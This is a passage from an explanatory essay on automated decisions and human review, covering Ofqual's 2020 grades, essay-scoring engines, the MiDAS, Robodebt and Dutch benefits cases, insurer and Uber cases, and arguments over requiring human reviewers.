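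Students could not appeal against their school's predictions or rankings. Ofqual's *Fairness in awarding* (2020) explained that nobody was better placed than teachers to judge a student's likely grade. A student could ask the school to check for errors in what it had submitted, and the school could appeal if its past results were a poor guide, for example because it had recently started admitting boys as well as girls. It could also appeal on behalf of unusually able students. But a student with an excellent mock exam result could not present it independently, although such evidence from outside the model is one of the best grounds for reversing a decision.

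Taylor told MPs that Ofqual had expected anomalous results for some bright students at schools with weak past results. Ofqual estimated that this affected about 0.2% of grades but said it could not tell in advance which ones to change. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that there had been little human review of individual results before their release, because the regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems. It said that public concern about grades that differed greatly from teachers' predictions was foreseeable and that the checks should have included such cases.

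Ofqual had also told the ICO, the data protection regulator, that the process involved no automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff took part. *A-levels and data protection* (2020), a post on the legal blog Information Rights and Wrongs, found this claim hard to reconcile with Ofqual's own privacy assessment. Teachers had supplied the rankings but could not change a calculated grade before its release, so their role was closer to providing data than to reviewing a decision.

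On 17 August, four days after releasing the A-level results, Ofqual withdrew the system. It announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020) that students would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, said in a *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results* that there was more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland abandoned similar systems. Taylor later argued that a better algorithm would not have made the grades much more acceptable, because students had no chance to affect the result by showing what they could do.

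### How software scores an essay

Essay-scoring software, often called a scoring engine, learns from answers that people have already marked. The American researcher Ellis Page built an early one in the 1960s. It used measurable features, such as an essay's length, as substitutes for qualities that a computer could not assess. Later engines added measures of grammar, vocabulary and organisation, but each feature's weight was still set to match human marks as closely as possible.

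Suppose an engine gives 1 point, plus 0.005 points per word, minus 0.1 points per spelling mistake. An essay with 400 words and five mistakes gets 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5 points. Another 100 correctly spelled words would add half a point, regardless of their meaning. The engine can match human marks well on ordinary essays, because students with more to say tend to write more, but it fails when someone adds words without adding ideas. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, demonstrated this weakness with BABEL, a program that generated meaningless essays full of long words, some of which got high marks from commercial engines.

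Newer engines use neural networks, which convert the whole text into numbers and learn from marked essays which patterns go with high scores. Developers no longer need to choose features by hand, but the engines may still fail to take meaning into account. *Calling Out Bluff* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that several neural engines did not lower an essay's score even when up to a quarter of it was replaced with unrelated material.

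A general-purpose language model can mark an essay without any training on that question. The teacher gives it the essay and the marking criteria, sometimes with a few marked examples. The model can also write a comment on the essay, but the comment may not accurately explain how the model arrived at the mark.

### Measuring agreement with human markers

Developers usually compare an engine's scores with those of human markers. The share of identical scores is easy to understand, but it treats a difference of one point and a difference of six as equally bad. Quadratic weighted kappa gives large differences more weight and allows for agreement by chance:

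κ = 1 − [ Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ ] / [ Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ ]

*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of essays that the human scored *i* and the engine scored *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of scores were paired at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

For example, a human scores four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the engine scores them 1, 2, 3 and 3. The squared differences are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.25. Pairing every human score with every engine score produces 16 pairs, whose squared differences average 2. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875.

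An engine can have a high kappa and still make serious mistakes. The next table compares human and engine scores for 1,000 essays. Both sets of scores have a variance of 2, and in the first row they have the same average.

| Engine's scores | Identical scores | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 700 correct, 300 wrong by one point | 70% | 0.93 |
| The same, but with two of the correct scores changed to six points too low | 69.8% | 0.91 |
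| Every essay one point too low | 0% | 0.80 |

Two students in the second row have lost six points each, but the kappa hardly changes. In the third row, every score is wrong. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012), by researchers at the testing company ETS, proposes a minimum kappa of 0.70, which both engines would meet. It also proposes that the average human and engine scores should differ by no more than 0.15 standard deviations. The third engine would fail that check, with a difference of 0.71. The second would pass, because checks based on averages are unlikely to find two bad scores among a thousand.

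The choice of test essays matters too. In *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, Ma and Zhang (2026) examined seven public data sets used to predict educational outcomes. One contained the final grades of 649 students at two Portuguese schools. When they split the students at random into training and test groups, a simple model explained 24% of the variation in grades. When they trained it on one school and tested it on the other, its predictions were worse than giving every student the average grade. These models predicted grades from students' circumstances and did not mark essays, but an essay-grading engine tested only on essays from the schools it was trained on could also perform worse at other schools than its test results suggest.

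### Human markers in Texas and Massachusetts

One way to add human marking is to have a person mark every essay and use an engine as a check. ETS has done this on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, and had a second person mark the essay if the first person's score and the engine's differed too much. This can catch a large mistake in any essay, but it saves little work because a person still reads them all. Saving more work requires letting the engine's score stand for most students.

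The Texas Tribune described the automated grading of written answers on the state's STAAR tests in *Texas will use computers to grade written answers on this year's STAAR tests* (2024). The state's education agency trained a scoring engine on about 3,000 answers that people had marked twice. The engine scores every answer, and people re-mark about a quarter of them. These include answers the engine scored with low confidence and unusual answers, such as those containing slang or another language. The agency expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year. Families can request re-marking for $50, which is refunded if the score rises.

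Referring low-confidence answers to human markers focuses their work where the engine is likely to be wrong. But this misses mistakes the engine makes with high confidence, so the state also needs to check a random sample of answers. Re-marking on request helps only students whose families or teachers suspect a mistake, and the fee may deter some of them.

Massachusetts uses both human and automated scoring for the English essays in its state tests, the MCAS, while people mark the other written answers, according to *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* by the state's education department (DESE). In 2025 a technical fault caused wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The errors affected 145 school districts, which works out at almost ten essays per district, although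 DESE described the average as one or two students per district.

A Lowell elementary school teacher discovered the problem in July, while schools were checking preliminary results. Three students' scores did not match their essays. When the district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, regraded the essays, two scores changed by one or two points and the third went from 0 to 6 out of 7. The state's contractor, Cognia, then rescored the affected essays, and DESE said the problem was resolved by early August.

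People had also marked 10% of the essays as a check. If these were a random sample, they would have included about 140 of the wrong scores among 75,000 essays, which would barely have changed average agreement, as in the second row of the kappa table. A rule to investigate every large difference, such as a machine score of 0 and a human score of 6, could have revealed the fault. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% may not be enough for high-stakes results. A larger sample would catch more individual mistakes, but some students would still depend on a teacher who knows their work and can see both the essay and the score to notice an error.

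Other states are also adopting automated scoring. New Jersey has awarded a two-year, $58.7 million contract for new tests on which machines will score about 75% of essays, according to the education newsletter ClassCloud.

### Language models as markers

*Can AI Grade Your Essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with 37 teachers on 20 German essays by students in years 7 and 8. The teachers and models scored each essay on ten criteria, such as expression and the logic of the plot. OpenAI's o1 performed best. Its overall scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the teachers', and it was fairly consistent when it marked the same essay repeatedly. The OpenAI models matched teachers better on language than on content, and the models tended to give higher marks than the teachers did. Twenty essays are too few to judge a system for a state exam, and all five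 models are now old.

In *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays* (2024), Johnson and Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o mark about 13,000 essays by American students on a scale from 1 to 6. Its marks were on average 0.9 points lower than those of human markers, and 1.1 points lower for Asian American students. If a school added 0.9 points to every mark to correct for this, Asian American students' marks would still average about 0.2 points below those given by human markers.

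A language model may also respond to characteristics that the student never stated. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias in Essay Scoring?*, tested GPT-4o on more than 25,000 essays. The model could often infer whether a student was a native English speaker. Its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. The inference did not necessarily cause the larger errors, because essays with more signs of a second language may be harder to mark. Removing names from essays would not solve either problem.

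Checking one language model's marks against another's would be much cheaper than employing people, but agreement between them is weak evidence of accuracy. Ma and Zhang warn that when the same automated process produces both the inputs and the scores used to test a model, good results may reflect the quirks of that process. Two similar models could agree because both reward the same polished phrases.

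### Explanations for students and teachers

Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023) tested explanations of automated essay marks in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation*. Some students received a description of how the system worked, some a statement of its accuracy, and some no explanation. Neither explanation affected trust or motivation, but the difference between the mark students expected and the mark they received had a large influence.

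An earlier experiment suggests that a short explanation can preserve disappointed students' trust in a grading system. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied 103 students on an online course whose marks came from classmates' assessments and a statistical correction. Students who got lower marks than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of the procedure. Adding details of the calculation removed the explanation's benefit. Both studies measured students' attitudes, so neither shows whether an explanation helps a student find a wrong mark.

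Teachers may also receive explanations of why a program expects a student to struggle. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations for a model that predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The larger of their two data sets covered 18,022 users of an online learning system. The model used 13 features, including past accuracy and time since the last practice, and TreeSHAP calculated the importance of each.

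The overall ranking of features hardly changed when the researchers trained the model on different groups of students or with different random seeds (rank correlations were between 0.989 and 1). Removing the highest-ranked features and retraining the model reduced its accuracy more than removing random ones. But two simpler ways of ranking features did about as well on this test, so the test does not show that SHAP has a particular advantage.

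Padi and colleagues warn that their examples for individual students are "not validated recommendations". An overall ranking averages over thousands of students, so individual differences can cancel out. Suppose a model attributes 8 points to lack of practice for Ana and 2 for Ben, and after retraining it attributes 2 for Ana and 8 for Ben. The average is 5 both times, but a teacher relying on the model would give extra practice to Ana before the retraining and to Ben after it.

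Testing the explanations helped the researchers find a fault in their work. A feature meant to measure difficulty had accidentally given an early version of the model information about the correct answers, and this feature accounted for 36% of the total SHAP importance. The test that removed features and retrained the model failed, which led them to the error. A teacher who saw only one student's explanation would probably have concluded that the student found the topic difficult.

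## Investigations of systems where review was absent or nominal

Ofqual withdrew its calculated grades within days, but public agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands kept faulty systems running for years. Courts, auditors and official inquiries later worked out who had checked the results. The evidence about two American health insurers is weaker, because it comes mainly from journalists and people suing the companies. The most recent case is an €825 million fine on Uber in August 2026, which the company is contesting.

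### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to look for fraud by people who had received unemployment benefits. MiDAS followed fixed rules that the agency called logic trees, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explains in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* (2020). When an employer's wage records did not match someone's benefit claims, MiDAS sent that person a questionnaire. People who used the online service had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. MiDAS had no way of assessing intent, but if people missed the deadline, it recorded that they had deliberately misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even from people who indicated they had not given false information on purpose.

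The agency then demanded the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the person did not pay, it took their tax refunds and part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo owed $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380 after she failed to answer a questionnaire. The agency had posted it to an online account she no longer checked, because she had stopped claiming benefits the year before.

Many findings also depended on averaged wages. Employers reported wages by quarter, while people claimed benefits by week, so the agency spread the wages evenly over the quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight weeks. The average is $500 a week, so this person would appear to have hidden $500 of income in each of those weeks.

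Staff could make fraud findings too, but they used the same logic trees. The consulting company CSG had advised the agency to have an examiner review every decision the system recommended. Under its proposal, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the system. The agency instead let MiDAS issue findings by itself. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the agency also laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud.

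Even the agency could not always tell whether a person had made a finding. Its witness in the lawsuit testified that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, whom the agency charged $32,748. But her file had the word "batch", which marked automatic steps, beside each stage of the decision. The stages occurred seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Mendyk admitted reporting her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake.

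The agency later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, about 70% of the findings were wrong by the agency's own later standards. Thousands of them were wrong even though an investigator had been involved. The table does not prove that investigators halved the error rate, since the cases referred to them may have been different from the start.

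Other published error rates are higher because they cover different cases. The 93% figure comes from an early state review of only some findings (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016), although Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, gives it as the system's error rate. The 92% figure comes from appeals. The state auditor found that judges had upheld only 8% of fraud findings, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), but people with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal. A reversal also did not always mean that the person owed nothing. In most of the cases the agency reversed, it concluded that people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

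An interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases that had involved staff. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of the claimants may have worked while receiving benefits. In another 15%, the agency obtained new information by contacting the claimant, and in 7.5% it already had information received after the original decision.

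Some officials saw the problem early. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against using the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". After staff warned the director that the system found fraud too often, she switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, according to the same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Three months later the Department of Labor formally found that the practice broke federal rules. In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement with claimants, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). In a separate federal case, the agency's supervisors won in 2023 because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to a summary of the Sixth Circuit's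 *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

A better explanation might have exposed the rule about unanswered questionnaires. The agency's notices explained why it thought it had overpaid someone, but not why it thought the person had lied. A notice with the reason "You did not answer our questionnaire" would have been accurate and easy to dispute, provided the person received it in time. But a feature attribution would not have exposed the averaged wages. It would have correctly attributed the finding to an income of $500 a week, without showing that this income was an average. An investigator could have caught the error by asking the employer for weekly wages, but not by working through the logic tree again.

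### Averaged incomes in Australia

Australia's Department of Human Services made a similar mistake in its Robodebt scheme by averaging yearly incomes. According to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, the department compared tax data with the incomes that benefit recipients had reported every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. The department could then claim that this person had hidden income in the 13 fortnights without work.

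Recipients had to confirm or correct their income, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they did not, the department used the average. This left recipients to do the checking that the department's staff used to do.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

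The fault was public knowledge long before the scheme ended. The summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry, notes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, who could overturn the department's decisions, also rejected income averaging in numerous cases. These members understood the error but could correct it only for the person whose appeal they were hearing, and the department kept sending the same kind of demand to everyone else.

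The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, the same month the Federal Court held such a debt unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled all debts that depended on averaging. The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal". It criticised former prime minister Scott Morrison for failing to investigate income averaging properly while he was the responsible minister, and in a sealed chapter it referred several people for possible prosecution, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

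### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Michigan and Australian systems used rules simple enough to write down, whereas the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of errors or fraud. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including as a risk indicator.

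An accurate attribution might have helped here, because an official who saw that nationality had raised a family's score would have had grounds to question the model.

But much of the harm came from a rule that officials applied after the model had selected a family. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority demanded the whole year's benefit back. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all of it. Explaining the risk score would not have revealed this rule, which the country's highest administrative court accepted until October 2019.

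One of the authority's lawyers had advised in 2017 that it had wronged parents and should compensate them. The affair became a national scandal only through the work of parents, their lawyers, journalists and two members of parliament. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authority, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims, and each receives at least €30,000.

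### Health insurance claims in the United States

The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna covered for it. When the two did not match, a company doctor signed the refusal. According to internal records that the journalists obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

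At that speed a doctor could not have opened a patient's file, let alone found out why the patient's own physician had ordered the test. Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and did not deny anyone care because the check took place after treatment. Policyholders sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

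Patients and their families have sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary, and that employees had to keep the length of stay within 1% of the estimate. For a 20-day stay, that would let a reviewer deviate by less than five hours. UnitedHealth says that doctors, not the software, make coverage decisions, using the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed.

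The lawsuit alleges an error rate of 90%, based on the share of appealed refusals that were later reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The error rate among the other 99,800 refusals would be unknown.

### Uber's drivers

The Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. It handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the regulator found that Uber had suspended accounts automatically for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had closed some permanently for persistently low ratings. Signs of fraud included unnecessary detours and accepting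 trips without intending to complete them. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

Uber says its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and no driver permanently lost an account on those grounds without human review. It also denies ever having automated permanent closures. But the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions it examined, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, France's data protection regulator. Being able to complain afterwards did not change this, because drivers had already lost their income from Uber.

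The company also calls the fine disproportionate and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and suspensions for suspected fraud. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet issued a final ruling. The regulator says the violations have stopped.

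In a separate 2023 case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found Uber's reviews little more than symbolic. The company did point to specific reviewers, saying that a risk team in Kraków had investigated every fraud signal by hand. But nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, and the court saw no examples of the team contacting a driver before making a decision.

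The 2026 case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights group took to the CNIL in 2020. An explanation such as "your rating was below the threshold" could have been accurate without showing whether the ratings were fair. A reviewer who phoned the driver might have learned that a suspicious-looking detour avoided a closed road. The regulator penalised Uber for deciding without human involvement, but its published findings do not include how many of the drivers had done nothing wrong.

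### Why the checks failed

The worst errors in the benefit cases lay in the rules or in how the agencies prepared the data, and explanation methods take both as given. A counterfactual explanation for the Australian worker would have been "If your average income had been lower, you would have no debt." This is true, but it assumes that average income was the right thing to measure. The worker could detect the mistake more easily than any software, because they knew which weeks they had worked.

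People's knowledge of their own circumstances helped only if they could prove it. MiDAS treated a failure to respond as proof of fraud, Robodebt treated it as acceptance of an averaged income, and Dutch parents had to document every payment. An agency that decides against everyone who fails to respond will make more mistakes about people who have moved house, lost their papers or never saw the letter. Review on request has the same weakness, because people have to know they can ask for it. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

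Adding reviewers would not have been enough without changing their work. The Dutch officials lacked information about the scores, Cigna's doctors reportedly lacked time, and Michigan's staff had to apply the rules that caused the errors. Australian tribunal members had what they needed to correct individual debts but could not stop new ones from being issued. Warnings from employees in Michigan ended the automatic findings there, but only after almost two years.

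### What case reports can and cannot show

The known failures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many systems exist or how many failures remain undiscovered. The known cases are also not a random sample, since they tend to involve large numbers of people, serious losses and someone with the means to sue or investigate. A system may never attract attention if it wrongly refuses a few hundred people a small payment, or if its reviewers correct its mistakes.

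Even the 70% reversal rate in Michigan covers only one agency's fraud findings over less than two years, so it cannot be applied to other fraud systems or to the benefit claims that MiDAS did not flag. Case reports are better evidence of how a safeguard can fail. They include testimony, internal advice and records, such as the late-night entries in Mendyk's file, that would not appear in a laboratory experiment or a company's written policy.

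## Arguments for and against requiring a human reviewer

A law requiring human reviewers would not by itself have prevented the failures in Michigan's benefit system, because the agency's investigators applied the same faulty rules as the software. Supporters argue that reviewers can contribute facts and judgment that a model lacks. Critics reply that reviewers make mistakes too and can make a bad system look safe.

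### Facts and judgment that a model lacks

The person affected may have information that the model lacks. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells a case that the data scientist Cathy O'Neil described. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because she had failed an automated background check. No one found the mistake in the check until one conscientious person looked into the result.

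Huq, a law professor, nevertheless opposes a general right to a human decision. He argues that if a model lacks a relevant fact, the agency should improve the data, which helps everyone. Correcting one case at a time may delay that improvement. Some laws also fix in advance which facts count, so an unexpected fact cannot change the outcome. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour works this way, unlike a duty to drive reasonably. But these arguments do not address wrong data. A fixed rule gives the wrong result when the record is false, and correcting the database next year would not help someone who needs housing now.

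In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022), Binns argues that only human judgment can provide individual justice, the assessment of each case on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. Better data would not answer this argument. Huq replies that people generalise too, and that good judgment often depends on it. For example, a loan officer who distrusts a vague business plan is probably remembering earlier borrowers. Binns also recognises that individual justice has to coexist with consistency, and that it becomes a source of inequality if only some people's cases receive human judgment.

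Huq accepts the argument only in a narrower form, for decisions that punish past conduct. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Someone who looks at the screen has evidence that would have been different if the colour had been different, unlike someone who knows only the statistic. A penalty based only on a statistic cannot deter anyone, because it falls on people whatever they did. Huq considers this a minor problem, since most government models make predictions. It is serious for fraud findings, however. In Michigan, an honest claimant who missed a questionnaire received the same penalty as a dishonest one.

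### A hearing and someone to answer for the decision

A hearing may matter even to people who lose. Huq cites research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, in which people were more likely to obey the law after an official had listened to them, although later work has challenged this evidence. He doubts that human decisions are always more dignified. An official may rush a benefit claimant's case or dislike the claimant, and some claimants might prefer an impersonal program. These points support letting people choose a human review, but not imposing one on everybody.

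Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the common argument that machines must be an improvement because people decide so badly. They say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq agrees in part. He would not let machines make decisions that have an ethical component, or decisions where the agency has no measurable proxy for the result it wants. The dispute is therefore mainly about predictions that agencies make in large numbers, such as those used for bail.

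Public opinion could determine whether the law requires a human reviewer, but that would not settle whether it should. Shany (2023) describes how supporters of new human rights have justified them through moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, which agrees with Huq, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

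A reviewer also gives the applicant someone to hold responsible, but it may be the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash. The EDPS quotes her as saying that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man after a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the companies behind the system also blamed its users. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it. The EDPS recommends that investigators ask why the system and its procedures allowed a mistake, not only why the operator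 failed to stop it.

Reviewers have different jobs under these arguments. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles, including correcting errors, protecting dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. They warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to address a machine's weakness without considering how the two will work together. The result can combine slow people with inflexible software. The three authors disagree about whether people or machines generally decide better, but agree that the law should specify the person's role and regulate the whole system, as it does for railways and nuclear reactors.

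### Whether machines face a stricter standard

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people often demand more detailed explanations from machines than from each other. An official can say "I doubted that she would repay", but cannot describe the brain processes behind the doubt, and the stated reason may not be the real one. Huq also considers human decisions about as opaque as those of machines.

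The comparison justifies requiring the same kind of reasons for decisions by officials and by models. But a fault in a model can affect every applicant, while one official's odd habits affect only that official's cases. A model is also easier to test, because an examiner can change one fact and run the same application again, which is impossible with an official who remembers the first version. Stricter testing for models therefore seems fair, even if people can't explain their decisions any better.

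Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases the right on what people need from any powerful institution. They have to know its rules to plan how to meet them, and to object when someone applies them wrongly. She calls this informed self-advocacy. It matters as much when an official decides as when a program does, so her argument avoids the double standard of expecting more explanation from programs than from officials.

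A right to an explanation does not automatically include a right to a human reviewer, since a refusal can be explained in a letter. But someone with the power to act on an objection needs to answer it. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedures. This right would add to rules for whole systems, so it could coexist with the better models Huq asks for.

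### How many mistakes reviewers can afford to make

Huq's most damaging objection is that reviewers also reverse correct decisions. He compares them to American judges after 2005, when the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. This added discretion increased the differences between judges' sentences, almost doubling them in some places, and some studies found wider racial gaps. However, a sentence outside the guidelines is not necessarily a mistake.

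A hypothetical benefits agency automatically refuses 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrongly. Reviewers check every refusal and correct half of the wrong ones, which leaves 250. If they also reverse 2% of the 9,500 correct refusals, they add 190 mistaken payments, for a total of 440 errors. At 3% they add 285, and the total rises to 535, more than the 500 errors without review.

If *W* is the number of wrong decisions, *R* the number of right ones, *c* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct and *r* the share of right decisions that they reverse, the number of errors after review is:

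(1 − c)W + rR

Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if *r* is below *cW*/*R*. Here that limit is 250/9,500, or about 2.6%. If the model had made only 100 mistakes, the limit would be 50/9,900, or about 0.5%. So as the model improves, reviewers must be more careful for review to help, while finding fewer mistakes to keep them alert.

Human review can increase errors if reviewers are rushed. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), Nevada officials planned to have an AI system draft recommendations on unemployment benefits and a human referee review each one. They hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. For example, if 500 of an agency's 10,000 refusals were wrong, and reviewers with five minutes per case corrected only 100 of them while reversing 2% of the right ones, the agency would end up with 590 errors instead of 500.

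The extra work of human review can also protect people. Huq accepts that requiring a human decision slows down the use of state power, though he does not think this justifies a general right to one. Australia's Robodebt scheme could issue hundreds of thousands of debt demands partly because staff no longer had to check each one.

### Choosing which cases to review

An agency could review some of the refusals instead of all of them. *How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) proposes bringing in human experts only on appeal. Suppose 150 of the 500 wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 500 of the 9,500 rightly refused. Alternatively, the model could refer the 1,000 cases with the lowest confidence scores, of which 200 are wrong. The table assumes that reviewers still correct half of the wrong refusals they see.

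| Cases reviewed | Number | Wrong refusals among them | Errors left if reviewers reverse 2% of right refusals | Errors left at 3% | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 440 | 535 | 2.6% |
| Random sample | 2,000 | 100 | 488 | 507 | 2.6% |
| Appeals | 650 | 150 | 435 | 440 | 15% |
| Referrals by the model | 1,000 | 200 | 416 | 424 | 12.5% |

Reviewing appeals or referrals does well because these cases contain a higher share of wrong refusals, so reviewers have fewer correct decisions to change by mistake. But the totals don't separate wrong refusals from wrong payments. At the 2% rate, reviewing everything leaves 250 people wrongly refused and 190 wrongly paid, while reviewing appeals leaves 425 wrongly refused and 10 wrongly paid. If a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong payment, the weighted harm is 940 under full review, 1,285 under review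 of appeals, and 1,500 with no review. Even at the 3% rate, full review scores 1,035 and remains the best of the four designs. The choice therefore depends on a value judgment about the two kinds of error as well as on the reviewers' skill.

Huq doubts that the right people will appeal, because wealth, social class and knowledge of the system may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of a case. A reviewer also cannot easily tell honest claimants from dishonest ones. If reviewers believed 20% of the undeserving appellants in the example, errors would rise to 525. But appellants can bring new evidence. If this helped reviewers correct 80% of the wrong refusals they saw, and they still reversed only 2% of the correct ones, errors would fall to 390.

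As with the Texas tests, referral misses cases where the model is confidently wrong, which can happen when a record is false. The EDPS suggests that a benefits system should also alert a person when documents conflict, for example when income records do not match declared income. It warns that sampling usually finds mistakes only after they have taken effect. A random sample still helps estimate the whole system's error rate, because appealed and referred cases are not typical.

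### Keeping reviewers independent and alert

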